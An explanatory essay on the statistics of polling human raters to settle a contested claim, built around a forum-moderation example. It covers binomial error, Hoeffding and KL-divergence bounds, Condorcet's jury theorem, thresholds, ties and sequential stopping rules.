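# How many human judgments are needed to settle one contested claim

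## Claims, raters and thresholds

When people disagree about whether a claim is true, one way to settle it is to ask more people and count the answers. Courts do this with juries, and governments with panels of experts. Technology companies pay thousands of people to judge whether a web page is spam or a comment is abusive, then train and test software on the results. A few answers can easily give the wrong result, but each additional answer costs money. The right number of people to ask depends mostly on how evenly opinion divides, which nobody knows before asking.

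Suppose the moderator of an online forum will remove a comment if most users find it offensive, and 55% of users would call it offensive if asked. The moderator doesn't know this figure and can only ask some of the users and count their answers.

Each person who judges the claim is a rater, and a vote is one rater's yes-or-no judgment. The agreement probability, p, is the chance that a rater drawn at random from the chosen population endorses the claim, here 0.55. The claim counts as upheld if p is above the threshold, t, which is one half for a simple majority. The margin, m, is the distance between p and t, here 0.05. Many papers instead use the difference between the two answers' shares, which they call the gap or the bias. Here it is 0.10, twice the margin. The error tolerance, a, is the highest probability of a wrong verdict that the moderator will accept, perhaps 5%. Many papers write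 it as delta.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), an analysis of toxicity labels on web comments, calls p "propensity", the proportion of all available raters who would label a given comment toxic. It calls the verdict that infinitely many raters would reach the "noise-free majority". For the moderator's comment, the noise-free majority is yes, and any real poll estimates it from a limited number of votes.

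A p of 0.55 can arise in different ways. Perhaps 55% of users firmly think the comment is offensive and the rest firmly disagree, or perhaps every user wavers and would say yes 55% of the time. With one vote per user, the counts look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask the same people again later, which they hardly ever do. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a check.

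### Votes as independent draws

The basic model treats a poll as a series of draws from a bag. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as drawing balls with replacement from a bag of unknown composition and naming the most common colour. The balls in that paper are repeated answers from an AI model, but they can also stand for human votes. For the moderator's comment, the bag contains 55 yes balls in every hundred. Each draw has the same chance of coming up yes, and earlier draws would not help someone who already knew the bag's contents predict the next one. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) makes the same assumption, as a first approximation, about paid raters on a Microsoft platform.

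Real polls rarely ask the same person twice, so they draw without replacement. This makes almost no difference in a population of many thousands, but it matters a great deal in a committee of twelve, where one can ask everybody and no estimate is needed.

Drawing raters at random ensures that the votes come from the intended population. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated what happens without it. Half of their simulated population was more inclined to call a tweet offensive, and half was less inclined. When the less inclined raters supplied nine of every twelve votes, the share of "offensive" votes fell, and it fell further the more the two types differed.

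The same set-up can reverse the verdict on the moderator's comment. If the lenient half of the users say yes with probability 0.35 and the strict half with probability 0.75, p is 0.55. In a pool with nine lenient raters for every three strict ones, the chance of a yes is 0.45. A poll of that pool would tend to reject a claim that most users endorse, and a larger poll would do so more reliably. A moderator who knows the true proportions can correct for this by giving the strict raters' votes more weight. Eckman and colleagues do this by copying the votes of the scarcer type, which adds no new information.

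Blind voting means that raters decide without seeing each other's votes or any suggested answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment in which 410 crowd workers assigned themes to quotations from community conversations, with five workers per quotation. Some workers saw themes suggested by an AI model. In the main comparison, majorities of workers who saw no suggestions endorsed 40% of the themes GPT-4 had proposed, while majorities of those who saw suggestions endorsed between 81 and 87%. Unanimous endorsement rose from 8% to between 28 and 38%. The suggestions had changed p itself, so collecting more votes in the same way would not have corrected the shift. The votes alone would not have revealed the problem, because the assisted workers agreed more often and so would have seemed more reliable.

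Raters who vote blind can't influence one another's votes, but they may still share evidence or habits of reading, as *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses at length. This does little harm for the moderator, because p is still 0.55 whatever led 55% of users to their view, and random draws from the users are still independent. Shared influences become a serious problem when the poll is meant to discover a fact.

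### Majority opinion and truth

The moderator wants to know what most users think, so p determines the right verdict. Since p is 0.55, which is above one half, upholding the claim is correct even if an ethicist would disagree. Abraham and colleagues explicitly take this view, defining the "correct answer" in their model as the most probable answer.

Other claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. For these, the quantity that matters is accuracy, q, the chance that a rater gives the correct answer. On a single claim, q equals p if the claim is true and 1 − p if it is false.

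The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if votes are independent and every rater has the same accuracy above one half, a larger odd-sized group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof. Adding two raters to an odd-sized group can change the verdict only if the existing votes differ by one. A correct majority is then overturned only if both new raters are wrong, and an incorrect one only if both are right. The net change in the majority's accuracy is a positive number times 2q − 1, where q is each rater's accuracy, so the majority becomes more accurate when q is above one half.

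Each extra pair of raters improves the verdict when 2q − 1 is positive (q above one half) and makes it worse when 2q − 1 is negative (q below one half).

On some real claims, raters are right less than half the time. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found that most people wrongly accept that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). In one of their pilot surveys, only 30% of respondents correctly accepted that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique. If that figure held for the whole population, one rater drawn at random would be right 30% of the time, a majority of three 22% of the time, and a majority of five 16% of the time. A poll of several hundred people would almost certainly reject the claim, because it would accurately measure a mistaken majority belief.

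A majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater even when the raters are experts. In the same research, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a work worth $100,000 above $30,000, while a majority vote of the professionals got it right only 10% of the time. The professionals all relied on the sensible assumption that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that assumption once per person. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a similar decline for repeated votes by an AI judge. On the one-fifth of items where a single vote was usually wrong, correctness fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven. Sorting the items by those same votes exaggerates the fall, but some decline is mathematically expected when single votes are usually wrong.

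For a claim with a correct answer, a 55% majority is weak evidence even when the percentage is known exactly. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, answers with 90% support were right about 90% of the time, while answers with 55% support did little better than chance, and small samples were not the cause. An answer with 55% support is wrong if it would have drawn more support had it been true, as "yes" presumably would if Philadelphia were the capital. The percentages depend on how the simulation generated its questions, so they should not be applied to other material.

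Condorcet's theorem may not help at 55%, because it assumes that accuracy exceeds one half on the question at hand, and counting votes cannot establish that. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that their own method identifies the most probable answer just as confidently when that answer is wrong. One alternative is to collect a different kind of information. Prelec and colleagues also asked people to predict how others would vote, and chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. Over 490 items, this made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting.

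It is not always obvious which kind of claim one has. Judgments of taste may have no correct answer at all, and *Jury Theorems* locates much of the trouble in politics in badly defined questions: does a presidential election ask who would best promote the public good, or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences? Harvey and colleagues list five reasons why human labels go wrong:

- raters fail to follow the instructions
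- the instructions leave the answer open
- the item itself contains too little information
- the answer depends on personal values
- the raters come from the wrong population

A 55 to 45 split could reflect any of these. Clearer instructions might change p substantially, whereas collecting more votes under the old instructions only gives a more precise estimate of the old p.

### Verdicts and errors

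A poll can end with the claim upheld, with the claim rejected, or with no verdict. No verdict is a valid result, meaning that the votes so far do not settle the question, and some stopping rules make it a formal outcome. In statistics, Jones and Tukey argued in 2000 for reporting an inconclusive comparison similarly, with the direction of the difference "not yet determined", according to a summary quoted in *on the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023). The moderator still has to decide what to do with the comment in the meantime. Presumably they would leave it up, but doing so by default is different from announcing that most users find it harmless.

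A verdict is wrong if it upholds a claim whose p is below the threshold or rejects one whose p is above it. Only one of these errors is possible for any given claim. If p is 55%, the moderator can err only by rejecting the claim, and if p is 45%, only by upholding it. Since the moderator doesn't know which side of the threshold p is on, the procedure has to keep the risk of each error within its tolerance. The two tolerances can differ. Someone who thinks wrongly removing content is worse than wrongly leaving it up can set a stricter limit on wrongful removal.

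Under a simple majority, the wording of the claim does not matter. If the moderator had asked whether the comment was acceptable, 45% would have said yes and the comment would still have come down (assuming that everyone treats "acceptable" as the opposite of "offensive"). Voting theorists call this property neutrality. Pacuit (2012), in *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, defines it as the requirement that the names of the options do not matter.

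Under a supermajority threshold, the outcome can depend on how the question is worded. If the moderator requires two thirds, "the comment is offensive" fails with 55% support, and "the comment is acceptable" fails with 45%. The same happens to every claim with p between one third and two thirds, so whoever words the question decides which side carries the burden of proof. That can be deliberate, as when a court requires more than a bare majority to convict because it considers a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal.

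Changing the threshold can have a large effect. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the unassisted workers endorsed 40% of the AI's themes when three votes out of five sufficed, 24% when four were needed, and 8% when all five were, with the same votes counted each time. Raising the threshold also changes the margin between it and a claim's support. The moderator's claim lies 0.05 above one half but about 0.12 below two thirds, so it is easier to reject at a two-thirds threshold than to uphold at one half.

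### What "contested" means

A claim is contested when p is far from both 0 and 1, so that a substantial share of raters would vote each way. A contested claim can still be far from the threshold. For example, a claim that 70% of raters endorse is contested, but it is well above the threshold for a simple majority and only slightly above a two-thirds threshold.

Closely divided claims are common enough to matter. Eckman and colleagues studied 3,000 tweets with twelve votes each, and for 267 of them, between 40 and 60% of the votes were for "offensive". Abraham and colleagues examined 2,700 questions on the Microsoft platform, each with at least 50 answers, and found that the gap between the two leading answers was spread almost evenly from near-ties to near-unanimity.

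With only a few votes it is hard to tell which claims are the divided ones. Suppose five raters judge a claim and three say yes. It is tempting to conclude that opinion is split and that the yes side is slightly ahead, but very different populations produce this result quite often:

| Share of the population that would endorse the claim | Chance of exactly three yes votes out of five |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7% |
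| 80% | 20% |
| 55% | 34% |
| 45% | 28% |
| 30% | 13% |

Three yes votes in five are only about 1.2 times as likely when 55% of the population would vote yes as when 45% would, although the correct verdicts are opposite. A standard 95% confidence interval for p, the share who would vote yes, runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.95. If every value of p was equally likely beforehand, which is close to what the Microsoft data suggest, there is still about a one in three chance that most of the population would vote no.

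## Error when the number of votes is fixed in advance

The moderator's simplest plan is to ask a fixed number of users and follow the majority. The number of votes, n, and the agreement probability, p, then determine the exact chance of a wrong verdict.

### Counting the wrong majorities

If 80% of the population would endorse a claim and three raters are drawn at random, the majority is wrong when at most one of them says yes. All three say no with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Exactly one says yes with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.096, because the single yes can come from any of the three raters. The total probability of error is 0.008 + 0.096 = 0.104, or 10.4%.

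With five raters, the majority is wrong if there are two yes votes or fewer:

- no yes votes: 0.2⁵ = 0.0003
- one yes vote: 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0064
- two yes votes: 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.0512

The 10 in the last line is the number of pairs among five raters. The sum is 0.058, so adding two raters cuts the error from 10.4% to 5.8%. Almost nine tenths of the remaining error comes from polls that the wrong side wins three votes to two.

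The same reasoning works for any n. The chance of exactly k yes votes is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. This is the binomial distribution. If p is above one half and n is odd, the probability of a wrong majority is the sum of these terms from k = 0 up to k = (n − 1)/2, which statisticians call a tail of the distribution. A claim with 45% support has the same error as one with 55%, since only the names of the answers change.

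Adding up the tail for larger and larger polls gives the smallest odd number of votes that brings the error down to 5%:

| Share who would endorse the claim | Smallest odd number of votes | Error with that many votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 7 | 3.3% |
| 70% | 17 | 4.0% |
| 60% | 67 | 4.8% |
| 55% | 269 | 5.0% |
| 51% | 6,763 | 5.0% |

(At 70% support, 15 votes miss the target by a hair, with an error of 5.001%.)

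The moderator's comment, with 55% support, therefore needs 269 votes. A single vote would give the wrong verdict 45% of the time, five votes 41%, and eleven votes 37%, so the first few extra raters reduce the error only slightly. Even 101 votes give the wrong verdict 16% of the time.

### Why the number grows so fast

A short formula reproduces most of the table and explains its shape. Over many polls of the same size, the share of yes votes averages p, and it typically strays from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard deviation. The verdict is wrong when the share strays past the threshold, a distance m away. For large n the share follows a bell curve closely, and a bell curve puts 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations below its centre. Call that number z. The error is then 5% when the margin equals z standard deviations:

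m = z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = z² × p(1 − p)/m²

The factor z² depends on the error tolerance. It is 2.7 for a tolerance of 5%, 5.4 for 1% and 9.5 for 0.1%, so a tolerance 50 times stricter requires only about 3.5 times as many votes. At 55% support, the exact number of votes needed rises from 269 to 539 and then to 951.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a single vote. It peaks at 0.25 when opinion divides evenly and is still 0.2475 when 55% of raters agree. At 90% agreement it is only 0.09, because counts vary less when nearly all raters agree.

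The margin has the largest effect on the number of votes needed, because the formula divides by its square. Lowering support from 60% to 55% halves the margin, from 0.10 to 0.05, and roughly quadruples the votes needed, from 67 to 269. Going from 55% to 51% divides the margin by five and multiplies the votes by 25. With any other method of polling independent raters, the votes needed also grow with the inverse square of the margin as it shrinks.

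For small polls, the formula slightly underestimates the number of votes needed. At 80% support it gives 4.8, which rounds up to five, but five votes have an error of 5.8%, and seven are needed. The formula is off because it uses a smooth curve to approximate a count that, with five votes, can take only six values.

### A guaranteed bound

Since the bell curve can understate the number of votes, researchers who want a guarantee often use an inequality from Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a 1963 paper reprinted in 1994. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form. If independent quantities each stay within fixed limits, the chance that their sum misses its expected value by s or more in a given direction is at most exp(−2s²/R), where R adds up the squared widths of the limits. A vote is either 0 or 1, so each width is 1 and R is n.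 A wrong majority requires the count to fall short by at least nm. Substituting these values gives

probability of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−2nm²)

The right-hand side equals the error tolerance a when n = ln(1/a)/(2m²). For the moderator's comment, that is 3.0/0.005, or about 600 votes.

| Share who would endorse the claim | Exact | Bell-curve formula | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 10 |
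| 80% | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| 70% | 17 | 15 | 38 |
| 60% | 67 | 65 | 150 |
| 55% | 269 | 268 | 600 |
| 51% | 6,763 | 6,762 | 14,979 |

The last two columns round up to the next whole vote.

At 55% support, the bound more than doubles the number of votes required. With 269 votes the error is 5%, but the bound guarantees only that it is below 26%. The bound is loose partly because it has to hold for every p, so it uses the largest possible variance, 0.25. This loosens the bound very little at 55% support but a great deal at 90%.

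The rest comes from a factor that Hoeffding's exponential leaves out. The area of a bell curve beyond z standard deviations shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2), but is smaller than that by this factor. At z = 1.645, exp(−z²/2) is 0.26 and the area is 0.05. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added missing factors of this kind to two of the theorems. The omission matters less when less error is allowed. At 55% support, the bound requires 2.2 times as many votes as the bell-curve formula for a 5% error, but only about 1.5 times as many for 0.1%.

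The bound requires only the margin, not p itself, and it still holds if raters have different chances of saying yes, as long as they vote independently. But anyone planning a simple majority poll can calculate the exact tail probability on a computer, and relying on the bound instead would mean collecting more than 300 unnecessary votes on the moderator's comment.

### Thresholds other than one half

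The bell-curve formula works for any threshold if m is the distance from p to that threshold. Suppose the forum closes a discussion only if more than 80% of users would support closing it, and 85% would. Then m = 0.05 and p(1 − p) = 0.1275, so the formula gives about 138 votes.

That figure protects against only one kind of mistake. If the forum upholds the claim whenever more than 80% of the votes are yes, a claim with exactly 80% support will still pass about half the time, even though it should fail. A forum that set a high threshold because it takes closing discussions seriously would probably not accept that error rate.

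To control both errors, the forum has to set the pass mark somewhere above 80%. The pass mark must be 1.645 standard deviations above 80%, so that a claim at the threshold passes only 5% of the time, and also 1.645 standard deviations below 85%, so that a claim with 85% support fails only 5% of the time. The two distances have to fit into a gap of 0.05:

1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20/n) + 1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15/n) = 0.05

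The solution is n = 620, with a pass mark of about 82.6%.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of an engineering statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the general version:

n = ((z₁√(t(1 − t)) + z₂√(p(1 − p)))/m)²

Here z₁ is set by the tolerated rate of wrongly upholding a claim and z₂ by the tolerated rate of wrongly rejecting one. The handbook's example is a factory manager who wants to detect a rise in the share of defective products from 10% to 20%, which requires checking 102 items. The handbook also cites a recommendation to add 1/m to the result because counts are whole numbers. This raises the manager's figure to 112 and the forum's to about 640. The addition is worth making because with 641 votes and a pass mark of 530, both of the forum's error rates are just under 5%, while with about 620 votes, one of them is slightly over.

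The two tolerances can differ. If the forum accepts only a 1% chance of wrongly closing a discussion but a 5% chance of wrongly leaving one open, it needs about 920 votes before the correction.

The 269 votes for the moderator's comment give the weaker kind of protection. They limit the error to 5% if support is at least 55% or at most 45%, but a simple count would still remove a comment with exactly 50% support about half the time. To have at most a 5% chance of removing such a comment, and at most a 5% chance of keeping one with 55% support, the moderator would need about 1,080 votes. That is four times as many, because the two levels of support to tell apart differ by 5 points instead of 10. The same 5-point gap needs 620 votes at the 80% threshold, where individual votes vary less.

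Before comparing two sample sizes, then, one has to check which mistakes each of them controls.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

So far, the right verdict has meant the majority view in the population. If the claim has a correct answer, the same calculations apply, with p replaced by each rater's accuracy, q. Condorcet's two conclusions then follow if raters are independent and share an accuracy above one half: a larger odd-sized group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

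The first conclusion comes from comparing the binomial tail for n votes with the tail for n + 2. The difference is the "positive number times 2q − 1" in the short proof by Shteingart and colleagues, who also work out the number. Writing n as 2k + 1, the two extra votes raise the majority's accuracy by

C(n, k) × (q(1 − q))ᵏ⁺¹ × (2q − 1)

For q = 0.8, going from three votes to five lowers the error by 3 × 0.16² × 0.6 = 0.046, which is the drop from 10.4% to 5.8% found above. The next two votes lower it by only 2.5 percentage points. When accuracy is 55%, going from one vote to three lowers the error by 2.5 points, and going from 267 to 269 lowers it by about 0.06 points. Every added pair reduces the error, but at this accuracy it takes many small reductions to reach a low error rate.

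For the second conclusion, the share of correct votes averages q, and its variance, q(1 − q)/n, shrinks towards zero. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses nothing but an average and a variance, then limits the error to

q(1 − q)/(n(q − ½)²)

This bound falls to zero as n grows, which proves the theorem, but it is far too loose for planning. At q = 0.55, the bound reaches 5% only after 1,980 votes, over seven times the number actually needed.

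When a poll uses random sampling to find out what most people think, it meets both assumptions of Condorcet's theorem. Accuracy exceeds one half by definition, because the majority answer is the one that more than half the population would give (except in an exact tie), and random sampling makes the responses independent. A large enough opinion poll is therefore almost certain to identify the majority view. In a poll about facts, both assumptions may be false. Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, review the work that grew out of Condorcet's result, on how a group's accuracy depends on its members' competence, its voting rule and its size.

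### Ties and even numbers

The tables use odd numbers because an even number of votes can end in a tie. At 80% support, four votes produce a tie 15.4% of the time and a wrong majority 2.7% of the time. The error rate therefore depends on how the moderator treats ties.

With four votes and a coin toss to settle ties, half of the ties go wrong and the total error is 10.4%, the same as with three votes. In general, adding one vote to an odd number of votes doesn't change the error when a coin toss settles ties. The extra vote can affect the result only by turning a one-vote lead into a tie, and the coin toss is then right as often, on average, as the lead would have been.

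If a tie counts as a failure, the fourth vote raises the error to 18.1%. If a tie means the claim is rejected, the error rises only for claims that should be upheld. Four raters then wrongly reject a claim with 80% support 18.1% of the time, but wrongly uphold one with 20% support only 2.7% of the time. A moderator who worries much more about wrongful removal than about failing to remove something might want this rule.

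The moderator can also treat a tie as no verdict. The fourth vote then cuts wrong verdicts from 10.4% to 2.7% but leaves about one claim in seven undecided.

### More than two answers

Suppose the moderator offers three labels, and 40% of users would call the comment offensive, 35% rude but acceptable, and 25% harmless. Under plurality rule, the label with the most votes wins, which here is "offensive". But 60% of users would choose another label, so a yes-or-no question about offensiveness might well have produced the opposite result.

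Plurality voting can find the correct answer even when most raters get it wrong. *Jury Theorems* describes a result that the philosophers Christian List and Robert Goodin published in 2001. If raters judge independently, share the same probabilities of choosing each answer, and are more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, then plurality approaches certainty of picking the correct answer as the group grows. With four options, a 30% chance that each rater chooses correctly could be enough.

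The number of votes depends mainly on the gap between the top two answers. Each vote adds one to the leader's lead, subtracts one, or leaves it alone. If the top two have shares p₁ and p₂, and g is the gap between them, the bell-curve formula becomes

n = z² × (p₁ + p₂ − g²)/g²

For the three labels, g is 0.05 and the moderator needs about 810 votes. A two-way split with the same gap, 52.5% to 47.5%, needs about 1,080. The three-way poll needs fewer votes because a quarter of them go to "harmless" and add no noise to the difference between the other two labels' counts.

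Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, prove an upper bound on the error for paid online raters. If there are L possible answers, every rater votes, and the wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, the error is at most (L − 1) × exp(−ng²/2), where g is the gap between the correct answer's share and that of each wrong one. With two answers, g is 2m and the formula becomes Hoeffding's bound. With four answers at 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, about 205 votes guarantee an error of at most 5%. The assumption that wrong answers are equally likely is strong. If 40% of raters choose the correct answer but 35% choose the same wrong one, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05 and more votes are needed.

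### Small pools of raters

All the figures so far assume a very large population. In a small one, each answer also removes some of the uncertainty about the rest. Polling n people out of N without asking anyone twice multiplies the variance of the yes share by (N − n)/(N − 1). If a poll of an unlimited population needs n votes, a population of N needs only

nN/(N + n − 1)

Instead of 268 votes, the moderator needs about 265 on a forum with 20,000 users, 212 on one with 1,000, and 73 on one with 100. Hoeffding's bound also holds for sampling without replacement, but without a similar correction, it doesn't lower the number of votes needed on a smaller forum.

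The discount applies only if the pool is the whole population that the verdict is about. Suppose the moderator recruits 100 volunteers at random from a large forum and asks all of them. The poll measures the volunteers' opinion perfectly, but they are still a sample of the forum's users. If 55% of all users find the comment offensive, the volunteers' majority will be on the wrong side about 16% of the time. The same problem affects companies that use a fixed panel of raters to learn what their customers think.

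### Repeat allocation

Companies that buy labels for training software face this problem thousands of times a day. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) states it as an optimisation problem called Repeat Allocation, which is to find the smallest odd n for which the binomial tail is no greater than a chosen tolerance. (The paper is mainly about cancelling answers that are likely to end up in the minority, before anyone does the work of giving them.) It uses φ for the chance that a randomly drawn worker gives a wrong answer, which is 1 − q in the notation used here, and assumes that φ is at most one half, although no number of votes is enough when φ is exactly one half.

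Liao and colleagues also prove a sharper guarantee than Hoeffding's. Any odd n of at least ln(1/a)/I is enough, where

I = −½ ln(4φ(1 − φ))

is the rate at which each vote reduces the error. When workers are right 90% of the time, this gives 7 votes for a 5% error, compared with Hoeffding's 10 and the true minimum of 3. At 55% it gives 597, hardly an improvement on 600. They show too that for very strict tolerances the true minimum grows in proportion to ln(1/a), with 1/I as the constant. Extreme reliability is therefore more affordable than one might think. At 55%, cutting the error from one in a thousand to one in a million takes the poll from 951 votes to about 2,250.

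The formula requires a value for φ, and using the average over many past tasks can be badly misleading. Liao and colleagues had workers on a professional platform answer questions about street photographs, such as whether an object was a human being. In the larger of their two datasets, which had just over a million answers, 4.2% of answers disagreed with the majority or said the question couldn't be solved. (This only approximates φ, since the majority may be wrong.) If every question had an error rate of 4.2%, the majority of five votes would be wrong 0.07% of the time.

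But the errors were very unevenly spread, and a small share of the images drew many of the disagreements. If workers are wrong 1% of the time on nine tenths of the questions and 33% of the time on the other tenth, the average error rate is still 4.2%. With five votes per question, however, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time, roughly thirty times as often as if every question had the average error rate. Nearly all of these mistakes are on the hard questions, where the majority of five is wrong 20% of the time. Three votes would have been plenty for the easy ones. The platform partly allowed for this by assigning between five and twelve workers to each question, depending on how ambiguous it seemed.

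## Claims that lie close to the threshold

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. No other method of reading the votes can avoid this, because votes on a close claim contain very little information about which side of the threshold it is on.

### What one vote reveals

Suppose the moderator knows that support is either 55% or 45% and only has to find out which. A hundred votes would contain about 55 yes votes in the first case and 45 in the second, give or take 5. If the two possibilities are instead 51% and 49%, the expected counts are 51 and 49, still give or take 5, so the two populations produce almost the same results.

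A yes vote is 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, times as likely if support is 55% as if it is 45%. A no vote points the other way by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying factors becomes adding steps, each vote moves the evidence by ln(1.22) = 0.20 towards one possibility or the other. When support really is 55%, 55% of the steps go in the right direction and 45% in the wrong one. The average progress per vote is therefore

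(0.55 − 0.45) × ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.020

Statisticians call this average the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two populations. For an actual level of support p and a rival level r, it is

KL(p, r) = p × ln(p/r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

The divergence is zero if the two levels are equal, and positive otherwise. It adds up over independent votes, so 100 votes have 100 times the divergence of one vote.

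When the split is 52.5% to 47.5%, each step shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10, and the surplus of right steps over wrong ones shrinks from 10% of the votes to 5%. Average progress per vote therefore falls from 0.02 to 0.005, so halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed.

All of this holds however the moderator interprets the votes. When the two possibilities mirror each other, the accumulated evidence depends only on how far one answer leads the other. So in a poll of fixed size, no method can have a lower error rate than a simple majority under one possibility without having a higher one under the other. Liu and colleagues compared several methods in simulations with known answer shares. When the two leading answers were 5 percentage points apart or less, the majority of 200 simulated answers was wrong 21 to 33% of the time. Two more elaborate methods, which discard unpromising answers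 in stages, were wrong 35 to 44% of the time.

### A lower bound for any method

The moderator doesn't actually know that support is 55% or 45%. It could be anything, and the moderator may want a rule whose error stays below the tolerance a whatever p is. Shah, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Mode Estimation with Oracle Queries*, proved a lower bound on the average number of votes for any such rule, including rules that decide after each vote whether to continue. For a simple majority, it is

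average number of votes ≥ ln(1/(2.4a)) / KL(p, ½)

The proof compares the actual population with a hypothetical one on the other side of the threshold. Suppose support is 55% in the actual population and 49.99% in the hypothetical one. A rule with a 5% error tolerance has to uphold the claim at least 95% of the time in the first and at most 5% of the time in the second.

If the rule stops after a varying number of votes, the average total divergence is the average number of votes times the divergence per vote, by a lemma that Abraham Wald published in 1944. The verdict depends only on the votes and perhaps some coin tosses, so it can't separate the two populations better than the votes do. This is the data-processing inequality.

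The verdict is itself a yes-or-no outcome, with a probability of at least 0.95 in one population and at most 0.05 in the other. The divergence between those two probabilities is 2.65, so the votes must supply a divergence of at least 2.65. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) gives the simpler expression ln(1/(2.4a)), which is always a little smaller. At a tolerance of 5% (a = 0.05), it equals 2.12.

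So the average number of votes times KL(p, r) must be at least 2.12, and this has to hold for every rival r below one half. The closer the rival is to one half, the harder it is to exclude, so the strictest requirement comes from r = ½. For the moderator's claim,

KL(0.55, ½) = 0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) = 0.0050

and 2.12/0.0050 is about 420 votes. With 2.65 in place of 2.12, the bound rises to about 530. (Shah and colleagues also print a simplified formula that avoids the divergence, but it gives only 117 votes here.)

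| Share who would endorse the claim | Divergence from one half | Lower bound on average votes, 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.368 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 11 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 26 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 105 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 420 |
| 51% | 0.00020 | 10,600 |
| 50.1% | 0.0000020 | 1,060,000 |

Near one half, the divergence is almost exactly 2m², so the bound at this tolerance is about 1.06/m². The bound applies to the average number of judgments, and a single poll can finish much sooner or much later. Later sections describe rules that nearly attain the bound.

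The same argument works for other thresholds. For the forum's 80% threshold and actual support of 85%, the divergence is 0.0084 and the bound is about 250 votes. *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (Jain, Nair and colleagues, 2022) restates the bound for any number of answers. The rival population that is hardest to rule out is then the one in which the two leading answers tie and the others keep their shares. For the comment whose three labels have 40%, 35% and 25% support, the first two each have 37.5% in that rival population, and the bound is about 1,270 votes.

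A simple majority of 269 votes can have an error of only 5% at 55% support, despite the 420-vote lower bound, because it solves an easier problem. The 420-vote bound applies to methods that must work without knowing the margin. The 269-vote poll's guarantee covers only support of at least 55% or at most 45%, so the nearest rival it has to exclude is 45%. The divergence from that rival is four times as large, at 0.020, and the same argument gives a lower bound of about 106 votes on average.

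Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar disadvantage in a related problem, comparing the averages of two sets of bell-curve measurements. If experimenters know both averages but not which set has which, stopping early cuts the average number of measurements to about a quarter of what the best fixed-size test needs, provided the error tolerance is very strict. If they don't know the averages, this reduction disappears.

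### Why no number of votes is always enough

As p approaches one half, the divergence approaches zero and the bound grows without limit. Jain and colleagues conclude that nobody can choose a sufficient number of votes in advance, since p may be arbitrarily close to one half. If support were 50.01%, a poll of a million people would give the wrong verdict about 42% of the time.

Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, reach the same conclusion without information theory. A poll of fixed size can't meet a 5% tolerance for every p above and below the threshold, because its chance of upholding the claim changes smoothly with p. To meet the tolerance, that chance would have to jump from at most 5% just below the threshold to at least 95% just above it.

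At exactly 50% support there is no majority to find, and a stopping rule usually goes on asking. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) proves that if a rule treats the two answers alike and has a worst-case error of *a*, the probability that it ever stops on an exact tie is at most 2*a*. With a 5% tolerance, the rule would go on asking forever at least 90% of the time. When such a rule does stop on a tie, it picks each answer half the time. It would behave almost identically with a tiny majority for yes, and about half of its verdicts would then be wrong, so it can stop no more than 10% of the time if its error is to stay within 5%.

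For rules that eventually stop at every p except the threshold, the average number of votes grows slightly faster than 1/m² as the margin m shrinks. In 1964 R. H. Farrell proved that there is an extra factor of about ln(ln(1/m)). *A nonasymptotic law of iterated logarithm for general M-estimators* (2019) restates his theorem, which concerns deciding whether the average of bell-curve measurements is positive or negative. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) extends the result to much more general data, including yes-or-no votes.

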